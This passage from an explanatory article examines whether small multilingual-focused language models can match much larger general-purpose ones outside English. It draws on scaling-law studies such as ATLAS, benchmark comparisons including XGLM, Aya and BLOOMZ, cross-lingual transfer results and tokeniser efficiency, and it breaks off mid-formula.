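# Can Multilingual Training Let Small Language Models Match Much Larger Ones Outside English?

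## What is being compared, and where the claim comes from

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, translation tools and writing assistants, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers have trained many of the best-known models mostly on English, and these tend to work best in English. Some research groups instead choose the training text, vocabulary and practice examples to serve a stated list of languages. Several have reported that a small model made this way can do as well outside English as a general model several times its size. Udinmwen (2026), in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals*, reported that MORENA, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that Vambo AI built from scratch for 12 African languages, had outscored models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on a language benchmark while being eight times smaller.

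### Size, text and training

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training, so lower is better. A pretrained model continues text well but answers requests unreliably. Instruction tuning, a much shorter second stage, trains it on example requests with good answers. A larger model, called the teacher, often writes those answers.

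Pretraining computation depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a large study of multilingual pretraining, uses the standard estimate $C = 6ND$, which is about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter, with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. A small model trained on many tokens can therefore take as much computation to train as a large one trained on few.

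Languages differ greatly in how much digital text they have. Researchers call those with a lot, such as English, Chinese and Spanish, high-resource, and those with little low-resource. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (Data Science for Social Impact, 2026) reports that only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use, are in an African language. The cut-offs between categories are a matter of convention. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) sorts 101 languages into 24 higher-resourced, 26 mid-resourced and 51 lower-resourced ones. It puts Hindi in the top group, even though Hindi has less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in the web collection that Longpre and colleagues used.

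A multilingual-focused model is one whose makers chose its data, vocabulary and tuning to serve a stated set of languages well. A general-purpose model is one whose makers wanted broad ability and did not put language coverage first. Models can fall anywhere between these two types, and the number of languages a model covers does not settle where it belongs. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese models, lists 119 languages for Alibaba's Qwen3 and more than 140 for Google's Gemma 3, both general-purpose families. Tiny Aya, which Salamanca, Üstün and colleagues (2026) present in *Tiny Aya* as a small multilingual model, covers 70. It differs in the effort its makers spent on those 70, which included making separate versions for particular regions. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* describes a model between the two types. Its makers designed the vocabulary around Indian languages as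 well as English, code and mathematics, and it came fourth of eight similar-sized models on Indian-language tests and first on a coding test. EKA-1 could be classed as either type, and the choice would slightly change the conclusion about multilingual focus.

### What counts as a match

The strictest meaning of "match" is equal loss on the same text in the language being tested. Two models with different vocabularies split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so their per-token losses can't be compared directly. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by using a version of loss that does not depend on the vocabulary. The early comparisons behind the claim that small models beat large ones used test scores and people's preferences rather than loss.

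Equal accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is easier to report and easier to misread. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ a slope, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If a test is far too hard or far too easy, two very different models get nearly the same score. On a question with four options, moreover, the bottom of the curve is 25%, since guessing earns that much. So a tie can mean equal ability, or it can mean that both models are guessing. Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, ran into exactly this. On a test of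 whether two sentences are paraphrases, their models of 564 million and 7.5 billion parameters all hovered around 50%, which is chance. The small one "matched" the large one in a sense that nobody should care about.

For translation, a match usually means that both models get the same score for overlap with a reference translation. Two common measures are chrF, which compares sequences of characters and gives a score from 0 to 100, and spBLEU, which compares sequences of word pieces. For open-ended requests, a match means an even win rate, where a human or machine judge who sees both models' answers prefers each about equally often.

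These measures can give very different results. Üstün and colleagues compared their model, Aya 101, with mT0, an earlier model of the same size. The two models' average accuracy on four tasks differed by one percentage point, but human raters preferred Aya 101's free-form answers more than three quarters of the time. This was partly because Aya 101's answers were longer, averaging 310 characters compared with 49 for mT0.

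### What a fair test would hold fixed

An ideal test of whether language focus can replace size would compare a small focused model with a large general one that differ only in size and language focus. They would have the same release date, training compute, data quality and help from teacher models. They could not also have the same number of training tokens, because under the $6ND$ rule a smaller model with the same compute must be trained on more tokens.

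Release date probably distorts more comparisons than anything else on that list. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score, divided by the number the model actually has. Across 29 open models, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, matching a model eight times larger takes three doublings, or roughly ten months of ordinary progress with no language focus. *Tucano 2 Cool* gives the example of Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model, which rivals the 72-billion-parameter model of the previous generation, Qwen2.5, on several tasks.

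Xiao and colleagues fitted the rule to five benchmarks of English-language knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so the rate for Swahili or Tamil could well differ. The rule also seems to fail for stored facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026 and found that newer ones recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size. A newer model therefore has a large advantage over an older one of the same size on reasoning tests, but little or no advantage on tests of obscure facts.

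Some studies of multilingual training are controlled. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments, varying model size, amount of text and mix of languages. *Multi-SFT* (2026) isolates instruction tuning by comparing two versions of each of nine base models, one tuned on multilingual examples and the other on the same source datasets left in English. The multilingual version did better on multilingual benchmarks for seven of the nine models, and the English version did better in English, also for seven of the nine. This is good evidence that the language of the tuning data matters. But both versions of each model have the same number of parameters, so the result doesn't show how much of a size disadvantage better data can make up for. The well-known comparisons of small models with large ones are much less controlled.

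### XGLM beside GPT-3

Lin and colleagues at Meta AI released XGLM in 2021. The largest version had 7.5 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens in 30 languages, with English making up 32.6% of the tokens. They compared it with GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model, whose training text was 93% English.

The comparison used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, not the better-known version with 175 billion. XGLM was slightly larger and was trained on more text, so by the $6ND$ rule its training took nearly twice as much compute.

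At that roughly equal size, XGLM's multilingual focus put it ahead of GPT-3 by 7.4 percentage points on multilingual commonsense reasoning without worked examples, and by 5.4 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gains were largest in the languages with the least text in GPT-3's training data. On choosing the right ending for a short story, GPT-3 scored 49.4% in Swahili, no better than chance, and XGLM scored 65.0%. In Spanish the gap was under six points. Training on many languages weakened XGLM's English, where it trailed GPT-3 by an average of 10.9 points across eight tasks.

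In the same paper, Lin and colleagues also machine-translated the non-English questions into English and gave them to their own replica of the small GPT-3. It scored 72.6% on the story endings, averaged over languages, against XGLM's 65.4%. They point out that this may overstate how well the method works, because the non-English questions had themselves been translated from English. Still, combining a general model with machine translation was already a strong alternative to XGLM.

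### Aya 101 beside BLOOMZ

Üstün and colleagues built Aya 101, a model from Cohere's research arm, by tuning Google's existing 13-billion-parameter mT5 on instructions in 101 languages. One of the models they compared it with was the full-size version of BLOOMZ, which covers 46 languages and has 176 billion parameters, more than 13 times as many as Aya 101.

The comparison covers only four tasks, all of them multiple choice: picking a cause or effect, judging whether a sentence follows from another, finishing a story, and working out what a pronoun refers to. BLOOMZ does not appear in the translation, summarisation or question-answering results, because its tuning data included the test portions of those datasets. Nor did Üstün and colleagues include it in the head-to-head judging of open-ended answers. On the four tasks, where guessing would average about 46%, the scores were:

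| Model | Base model | Tuning data | Languages in tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | mT5, 13B | Aya mixture | 101 | 73.9% |
| mT0 | mT5, 13B | xP3 | 46 | 72.9% |
| mT0x | mT5, 13B | xP3x (xP3 extended) | 101 | 65.8% |
| BLOOMZ | BLOOM, 176B | xP3 | 46 | 65.5% |

mT0 is the most useful row for comparison because it has the same tuning data as BLOOMZ and the same base model, mT5, as Aya 101. It leads BLOOMZ by 7.4 points, which is most of Aya 101's 8.4-point lead. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced both mT0 and BLOOMZ, had already noted the smaller model's lead. It attributed the lead to mT5's architecture, its training objective (filling in missing stretches of text) and its longer pretraining. mT5 was trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 77 per parameter, while BLOOM was trained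 on 366 billion, or about two per parameter.

BLOOM was also a multilingual-focused model, trained on 46 languages with English making up only 30% of the text, so the comparison is weak evidence that multilingual focus matters more than size. Language coverage may still explain some of the gap, since the tests include languages such as Thai, which Sutawika and colleagues found only in traces in BLOOM's training text.

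Expanding the tuning data can also lower performance, as the mT0x row shows. Üstün and colleagues made mT0x by extending mT0's tuning data to 101 languages without much curation, and its performance fell to BLOOMZ's level. They blame the added data, much of it from a few repetitive datasets, more than a lack of capacity.

### Aya 23: depth against breadth

Later in 2024, the same group cut the list from 101 languages to 23 in *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024), which they called an experiment in "depth vs breadth". They wanted to escape the "curse of multilinguality", the drop in quality per language when more languages share a model of fixed size. On the languages it covers, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outscored the 13-billion-parameter Aya 101 on most tests. It scored 48.2% against 41.1% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, translated here into 14 languages,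 and 36.6% against 8.1% on grade-school mathematics in seven languages. The two models tied in summarisation.

Comparing Aya 101 with Aya 23 doesn't isolate the effect of covering fewer languages, because the models also differ in other ways. Aya 101 was built on mT5, which Aryabumi and colleagues date to 2019 and describe as outdated, while Aya 23 was built on Cohere's much newer Command models. The vocabulary and the source of the training answers changed too. Aya 101 learned from English answers put through a translation system, whereas Aya 23 learned from answers that a large model called Command R+ wrote directly in all 23 languages. Aryabumi and colleagues credit both the stronger base model and the shorter list of languages. The mathematics scores suggest that the base model accounts for much of the improvement, since the score in English alone rose from 10% to 48%. A clean test would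 train the same base model twice, once on 23 languages and once on 101.

The evaluation of Aya 23 also did not include much larger models. It compared the 8B model with Google's Gemma and Mistral's 7B model. The 8B model scored 0.6 points higher than Gemma on the translated MMLU, doing clearly better in Arabic and slightly worse in French. The evaluation compared the 35B model with Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token, so it is larger than the 35B model by total parameters but smaller by parameters used per token. Comparisons with plainly larger general-purpose models came with the next release, Aya Expanse.

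Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, either. On the story-ending test, the same model, Aya 101, scores 90.0% in its own paper and 60.4% in the Aya 23 report, which used different prompts and testing software.

Early results show that focusing on particular languages helps models of a given size, but they do not establish how much larger a model they can match as a result. The remaining questions are how the choice of languages, text and tuning could make up for having fewer parameters, and on which tasks it does.

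## How model size trades against language count and text

All the languages in a model share its parameters, so leaving some out should free room for the rest. This is the simplest explanation of how a small multilingual-focused model could keep up with a large general-purpose one. Several groups have measured this effect and found it real but modest. The amount of text in each language matters a good deal more.

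### The curse of multilinguality

The name comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which introduced XLM-R, a Facebook model for 100 languages. XLM-R is an older type of language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The team trained models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially in low-resource languages, where transfer from other languages made up for missing text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

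Conneau and colleagues blamed a shortage of parameters per language, and tested this by making the models wider as they added languages. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model did not, even though it was wider still. They attributed this to the vocabulary, which they kept at 150,000 entries regardless of how many languages shared it.

Adding languages can hurt a model in two ways. Each language gets a smaller share of the model's capacity, and unless training grows too, the model also trains on less text in each. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, separated these effects. They trained over 10,000 models for 252 languages. Each multilingual model trained on a fixed amount of text in one target language, between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, plus text in ten others. They then expressed the effect of the ten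 added languages as an equivalent change in the amount of target-language text. In low-resource languages, the added languages helped as much as up to 33% more target-language text. In high-resource languages they hurt, in some cases as much as removing 85% of the target-language text.

That is a severe curse of multilinguality, but the largest of these models had 45 million parameters, about a thirtieth of MORENA's size, and models that small run out of capacity early.

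### A formula for size, text and language count

The ATLAS study went up to 8 billion parameters. For this question, Longpre and colleagues trained models of eleven sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each language, and fitted the following law:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A\,K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss in one target language, $K$ the number of languages in training, $N$ the number of parameters, and $D$ the number of tokens in the target language alone. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because text cannot be predicted perfectly. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss from having too little text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The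 exponents $\phi$ and $\psi$ describe how each term changes with the number of languages.

The fit gave $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$, neither of which implies a large effect. The positive $\phi$ reflects the curse of multilinguality, with each doubling of the number of languages raising the parameter term by about 8%. The negative $\psi$ reflects cross-lingual transfer, which lowers the text term by about 3% per doubling.

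Longpre and colleagues calculate that a developer who doubles the number of languages and wants the same loss in each needs 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total text. Each language then has 83% of the text it had before, and transfer between languages makes up the difference. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.96 times the training compute. Training one model on all the languages therefore takes almost as much compute as training two models on half the languages each, though the single model is much smaller than the two combined.

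Running the law in the other direction gives the saving from covering fewer languages. At equal loss, and by the cheapest route in compute, the number of parameters scales as $K^{\phi/\alpha}$ and the text per language as $K^{\psi/\beta}$. The figures for doubling imply exponents of about 0.24 and −0.27. Suppose a developer cuts coverage from 140 languages, roughly the number listed for Gemma 3, to MORENA's 12:

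$$\frac{N_{12}}{N_{140}} = \left(\frac{12}{140}\right)^{0.24} \approx 0.55 \qquad \frac{D_{12}}{D_{140}} = \left(\frac{12}{140}\right)^{-0.27} \approx 1.9$$

The model can be about 1.8 times smaller, if it reads about 1.9 times as much text in each remaining language.

But the law was fitted on at most 50 languages, so it may not hold at 140. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, adapted the same formula to their own models, fitted it on runs with up to 50 languages, and used it to predict the loss with 200. The typical error was 0.63, about eight times the increase in loss when they expanded an ordinary model from 12 languages to 200, which was only about 0.08.

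Within the fitted range, the savings are smaller. Going from 50 languages to 12 allows a model about 1.4 times smaller, with 1.5 times the text per language, and going to one language allows a model about 2.6 times smaller. For a tenfold saving, the larger model would have to cover roughly 15,000 times as many languages as the small one. The world has about 7,000 languages, so dropping languages alone does not explain parity with a model ten times larger.

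### When a small model beats a larger one

Text is the more promising explanation. The condition below is a derivation from the ATLAS formula, not a result that Longpre and colleagues report. As $N$ grows, the parameter term shrinks towards zero, but the text term stays where it is. A large model's loss therefore remains above $L_\infty + B K^{\psi}/D^{\beta}$ however many parameters it has. Writing $s$ for the small model and $\ell$ for the large one, the small model wins against a rival of any size whenever

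$$\frac{A\,K_s^{\phi}}{N_s^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,K_s^{\psi}}{D_s^{\beta}} < \frac{B\,K_\ell^{\psi}}{D_\ell^{\beta}}$$

In words, the small model's lack of parameters and lack of text must together cost less than the large model's lack of text alone.

Hindi gives an idea of the amounts. Longpre and colleagues also fitted laws to models that read a single language. For Hindi, using a multilingual vocabulary, they got

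$$L \approx 0.63 + 1086\,N^{-0.43} + 5943\,D^{-0.43}$$

and their web collection held 7.9 billion Hindi tokens. By this law, a model with 1 billion parameters that reads all of them once reaches a loss of about 1.11. A model with 8 billion parameters gets there with about 4.6 billion tokens. A model of any size at all stays behind if it reads fewer than about 3.4 billion. An eightfold advantage in size is thus worth less than a doubling of the Hindi text.

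A smaller model can make up for its size only while the larger one is short of text. If the 8-billion-parameter model were trained on around 177 billion Hindi tokens, the smaller one would never catch up, because its parameter term alone would keep its loss higher. The collection has far less Hindi than that. The same calculation with the French law gives a threshold of about 173 billion tokens, and the collection holds 363 billion. On this reasoning, a small multilingual-focused model has a good chance against a much larger one in Hindi, but a poor chance in French if the larger model's makers used the available French text.

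These single-language laws leave out something important, which is everything else the large model reads. The main ATLAS equation replaces $D$ with an "effective" amount of text:

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_{i} \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\mathrm{other}}\, S(D_{\mathrm{other}})$$

$D_t$ is the target-language text. The sum covers up to three other languages that often appear alongside it in training, each weighted by $\tau_i$, which measures how much a token in that language is worth to the target. The last term combines the remaining languages. $S$ discounts repetition by counting the first pass over a text in full and each later pass for less. A language with $U$ unique tokens therefore never counts for more than $U(1 + 1/\lambda)$ tokens, however often its text is repeated, where $\lambda$ is a fitted rate.

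Transfer from other languages lowers the minimum loss the large model can reach. If, for illustration, 500 English tokens were worth one Hindi token, a general-purpose model trained on 2.5 trillion English tokens would gain the equivalent of 5 billion Hindi tokens. That would be enough for the 8-billion-parameter model in the example to match the smaller one without training on any Hindi text. The true rate for any pair of languages could be much better or much worse, and it can be negative.

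Repetition limits the small model. Swahili has 770 million tokens in the same collection. A developer can give Swahili any share of training, but after the first few passes, training mostly repeats text the model has already seen.

There is strong evidence that text in other languages matters. Longpre and colleagues tested their scaling laws on models larger than those used for fitting. They measured the predictions by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A law that counted only target-language text scored −0.75, while one that also counted the other languages scored 0.89. The condition for a small model to win therefore overstates the small model's chances wherever the large one gets useful transfer, and how often that happens depends on which languages help which.

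### Which languages help each other

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a drastic simplification: languages help others in their own family, and transfer between families is small enough to ignore. Their law for family $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{E_i + A_i N^{-\alpha_i} + B_i D^{-\beta_i}}{p_i^{\gamma_i}}$$

where $D$ is now the total number of tokens, $p_i$ is the family's share of them, and $\gamma_i$ measures how much the family gains from a larger share. The other letters play the same parts as before, with separate values for each family.

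Researchers trained more than 100 models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters, on 23 languages in five groups. In one test, they kept the Romance languages' share of the training text fixed and varied the balance of Germanic and Slavic text in the rest, and the Romance loss barely changed. When they instead split the languages of India between two groups, more text for one group lowered the loss of the other. This supports the idea of grouping, though the "Indic" group also contained Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, which linguists place in a different family from Hindi. The group's members may be linked partly by geography and borrowed words.

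The fitted $\gamma$ ranged from 0.068 for Germanic to 0.131 for Indic. Raising a family's share from a quarter of the training text to all of it therefore lowers loss by about 9% for Germanic languages and 17% for Indic ones. He and colleagues found that $\gamma$ did not change with model size. A larger share of Hindi text therefore lowers loss by the same percentage in large and small models, so it gives the small model an advantage only when Hindi makes up a smaller share of the large model's training text.

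*ShapleyLaw* (2026) objects that transfer also occurs between language families, and that a law for families can't predict the loss in a single language. The ATLAS results support the objection. On language mixtures left out of the fit, the family law had an $R^2$ of 0.70, against 0.82 for the version of ATLAS with separate weights for individual languages.

To measure transfer directly, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on pairs of languages, half the tokens in each, and compared them with models trained on one language. The score for source language $s$ and target language $t$ is

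$$\mathrm{BTS}_{s \to t} = -\frac{d_{\mathrm{bi}} - 2d_{\mathrm{mono}}}{d_{\mathrm{mono}}}$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{mono}}$ is the 42 billion tokens the single-language model was trained on, and $d_{\mathrm{bi}}$ is the number the two-language model needed to reach the same loss in the target language. Only half of the two-language model's tokens are in the target language, so if the source language makes no difference, it needs twice as many tokens and the score is zero. A positive score means the source language helped. The team measured fewer than 100 language pairs this way. They estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from how performance in each language changed when they trained a multilingual model further on another.

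Sharing a script helped most, and sharing a language family also helped. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. Yet the average score was negative both for pairs with the same script (−0.23) and for pairs with different scripts (−0.39), so a shared script usually reduces interference but doesn't produce a net benefit. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language tested.

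A developer also can't assume that if one language helps another, the reverse is true. Across all language pairs, the correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11, close to zero. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi do not.

Other studies disagree about what makes a language helpful. Chang and colleagues found that similar grammar mattered and that overlapping vocabulary added little, whereas the ATLAS team suspects that shared word pieces are a main reason a common script helps. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, compared English and Russian as the main supporting language for a set of mostly Slavic languages. The two worked about equally well when the supporting language made up no more than half the text. Russian worked slightly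 better from 60%, when the other languages had little text of their own, and a mixture of English and Russian worked better than either alone.

This partly weakens the case for a narrow regional model. If English helps as much as a closely related language does, a general-purpose model already has plenty of the most useful supporting text. Relatedness matters most for languages with very little text.

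In the ATLAS runs, larger models gained slightly more from helpful language pairs and lost much less from harmful ones, whose scores moved towards zero. The choice of training languages therefore matters more for a small model than for a large one.

### Adding capacity without adding computation

If the curse comes from a lack of parameters, storing more of them should relieve it even when the model does no more arithmetic per token. Mixture-of-experts models can test this because they use only some of their stored parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Dag and colleagues trained 64 configurations, varying the number of languages (1, 12, 50 or 200), experts (1, 4, 16 or 32) and active parameters. A model with one expert is "dense", meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The largest model has 32 experts and stores 9.7 billion parameters, of which 590 million are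 active.

As the training mixture grew from 12 to 200 languages, loss on the original 12 rose by an average of 0.0796 in dense models. It rose by 0.0648 in models with 4 experts, 0.0321 with 16, and 0.0135 with 32, which is 83% less than in the dense models. These figures compare models at points where they had trained on equal amounts of text in each language. Two repeats at one model size, with different random starting points, gave reductions of 82.6% and 66.4%, so the direction of the effect is clear but its exact size is uncertain.

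The penalty also depended on how long training lasted. Early on, the largest models had lower loss with 200 languages than with 12, and the penalty appeared only later. With 32 experts, the penalty took about 2.7 times as much compute to appear. This fits the idea that learning one language helps a model learn others while it has spare capacity, but that languages compete once that capacity is used up.

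A large mixture-of-experts model can cover extra languages with little loss in performance, so a small model gains less of an advantage over it by leaving them out.

However, an unchanged average can hide worse results in individual languages. Dag and colleagues examined how much more compute it would take for a 50-language model with 32 experts and about 190 million active parameters to cover 200 languages without making the original 50 worse. Restoring the average loss of those 50 took 1.92 times the compute, but 32 of them (64%), including both high-resource and low-resource languages, still had higher loss than before. Restoring all 50 to their previous loss took 2.32 times the compute.

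Under the ATLAS formula, going from 50 languages to 200 would take about 3.8 times as much compute. This estimate probably differs from Dag and colleagues' result because the formula assumes that each new language gets as much text as the old ones, whereas they gave languages with little text a smaller share.

### Studies that find little or no curse

Foroutan and colleagues pressed this point further. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always with 40% English, and spread the rest over 25 to 400 other languages. In one series they sampled the languages in proportion to the text available. In the other they flattened the distribution, so that small languages appeared more often than their share of the web would suggest. The results for English were:

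| Other languages | Loss, proportional | Loss, flattened | Task score, proportional | Task score, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

With proportional sampling, training on sixteen times as many languages did not change the loss on English, and loss on the other languages held steady too. With flattened sampling, loss on the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. Foroutan and colleagues blame limited model capacity rather than the number of languages itself. They also blame the poor quality of much of the text in very small languages, which flattened sampling repeats more often.

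Proportional sampling is an easy test, however, because the 400th most common language on the web has so little text that including it takes almost nothing away from the others. Longpre and colleagues ran a harder test by giving every language an equal amount of text, and found that adding languages hurt performance. Their test is closer to what someone faces if they want a model to be good at all its languages, not merely include them.

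Their experiments on English bear more directly on general-purpose models. With 30 languages and a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, raising the English share didn't increase loss in the other languages until it passed about 40%. When they kept non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, performance in the other languages stayed about the same even when English made up 60% of the total. So if a general-purpose model is weak in Hindi, the cause is too little Hindi in its training data rather than too much English.

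This also counts against the language-family law. Under that law, adding English to a fixed amount of Hindi text lowers the Hindi share $p_i$, which scales up the whole Hindi loss. With enough English, performance on Hindi must therefore get worse without limit. Foroutan and colleagues saw no sign of such a decline in mixes with up to 60% English.

In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (August 2026), Bafna, Verma and colleagues examined whether the curse is unavoidable for embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of words or texts. They call a set of embeddings perfectly multilingual if similarities between meanings have the same order in every language and each item lies closer to its translations than to anything with a different meaning. They proved that, to meet both conditions, the length of the list needs to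 grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

The proof starts with a good set of coordinates for meanings and adds a short block of numbers to identify the language. Translations then share the same meaning coordinates and differ only in the language block. Both requirements hold if the language blocks are distinct but close together. The number of distinct blocks that fit grows exponentially with their length, so 30 extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages. For comparison, the smaller version of XLM-R used lists of 768 numbers.

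The proof does not conflict with the penalty that Longpre and colleagues measured. It deals with where meanings are located, and it assumes that all languages have the same concepts. It does not count the parameters a model needs to store each language's words, spelling and grammar. It shows that a good arrangement of meanings exists, but not that training will find it.

Bafna and colleagues also trained small four-layer models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups, which differed in the total amount of text, how it was sampled, and the languages tested. Embedding quality fell in four of them as languages were added. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept a large amount of text. Together with the data-mixture experiments, these results suggest that shrinking text per language probably caused much of what earlier studies called the curse. Limited model capacity still plays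 a part, since Dag and colleagues matched the text per language and still found a penalty in dense models.

### From loss to task scores

All the laws above predict loss, but equal loss does not guarantee equal results on tasks. In Foroutan and colleagues' English results with 25 other languages, one way of sampling gave a loss of 2.678 and an average task score of 50.1%, while the other gave 2.675 and 43.2%. In their runs with a fixed total amount of text, making English more than half of the text raised the loss in other languages without lowering their task scores.

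Dag and colleagues tested their models on 14 benchmarks, with mixed results. On MultiBLiMP, which measures whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, extra experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12, as they did for loss. On two tests where the model chooses a sensible continuation or story ending, extra experts helped less with 200 languages than with 12. On a translated version of MMLU, the 200-language models scored about 25.6%, barely above guessing.

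Conneau and colleagues found in 2019 that their models kept improving on tasks after the measure of prediction quality had levelled off, and concluded that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. Much of the loss on ordinary text comes from spelling, grammar and common phrases, which may be why the grammar test tracked the loss most closely. A small model trained on plenty of Hindi can match a larger one on those and still do worse on questions that require reasoning or knowledge, where the larger model can use what it learned in English.

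## Vocabulary and pretraining text

To offset its size, a small model most needs text in the target language, so its developers have to find enough of it and choose a vocabulary that encodes it efficiently. One well-funded example is Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters for 70 languages from Cohere Labs, the research group behind the earlier Aya models. Salamanca and colleagues, who described it in a March 2026 report, pretrained it on 6 trillion tokens, or about 1,800 per parameter, compared with two per parameter for BLOOM. Tiny Aya takes little compute to run, but by the $6ND$ rule, training it took as much compute as training a model ten times larger on 600 billion tokens.

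Three smaller projects tested or documented choices that tend to get only a brief mention in large releases. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues, 2025) describes Gamayun, a model for 12 languages with an emphasis on Russian. *MiniLingua* (Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for 13 European languages, built on an academic budget. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes TransWebLLM, which was trained on English web pages and machine translations of them.

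| Model | Parameters | Languages | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 3.35B | 70 | 6T | 1,800 | 262,000 entries, new |
| Gamayun | 1.5B | 12 | 2.5T | 1,700 | 128,000, from Llama 3 |
| MiniLingua | 1B | 13 | 1.5T | 1,500 | 128,000, new |
| TransWebLLM | 1.3B | 10 | 1.5T | 1,150 | 32,000, from Llama 2 |

### How a tokeniser splits text

A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into tokens. Developers train it before the model, on a sample of text, usually with a version of byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It repeatedly finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in the sample and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. In an English-heavy sample, "t" and "h" merge early, "the" follows soon after,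 and most common English words end up as single tokens.

Other scripts are at a disadvantage from the start. The standard encoding stores an English letter in one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter in two, and a Hindi or Thai character in three, so their words begin in more pieces. Pairs from those scripts are also rare in the sample, so few of the merges go to them. Podolskiy and colleagues measured the average number of tokens per word for a range of tokenisers, including these:

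| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | English | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 50,000 | 1.08 | 6.21 | 4.01 |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 1.21 | 2.12 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 1.07 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 1.06 | 1.60 | 1.22 |
| XGLM | 256,000 | 1.13 | 1.45 | 1.20 |

XGLM had a large advantage over GPT-3 here, but makers of general-purpose models have since caught up in Russian and Arabic. A gap remains in rarer scripts. Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya's tokeniser with those of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, and found that it produced the fewest or nearly the fewest tokens per character in most scripts. It did especially well in Khmer, Telugu, Gujarati and Ge'ez, the script of Amharic.

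To get this result they changed the sample. They drew 50 gigabytes from FineWeb-2, a cleaned web collection. Sampling languages by the amount of text available would have handed most of the vocabulary to the biggest ones. So they put languages that share both a family and a script into groups, and gave language $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{w_i^{d}\, w_i^{b}}{\sum_n w_n^{d}\, w_n^{b}}$$

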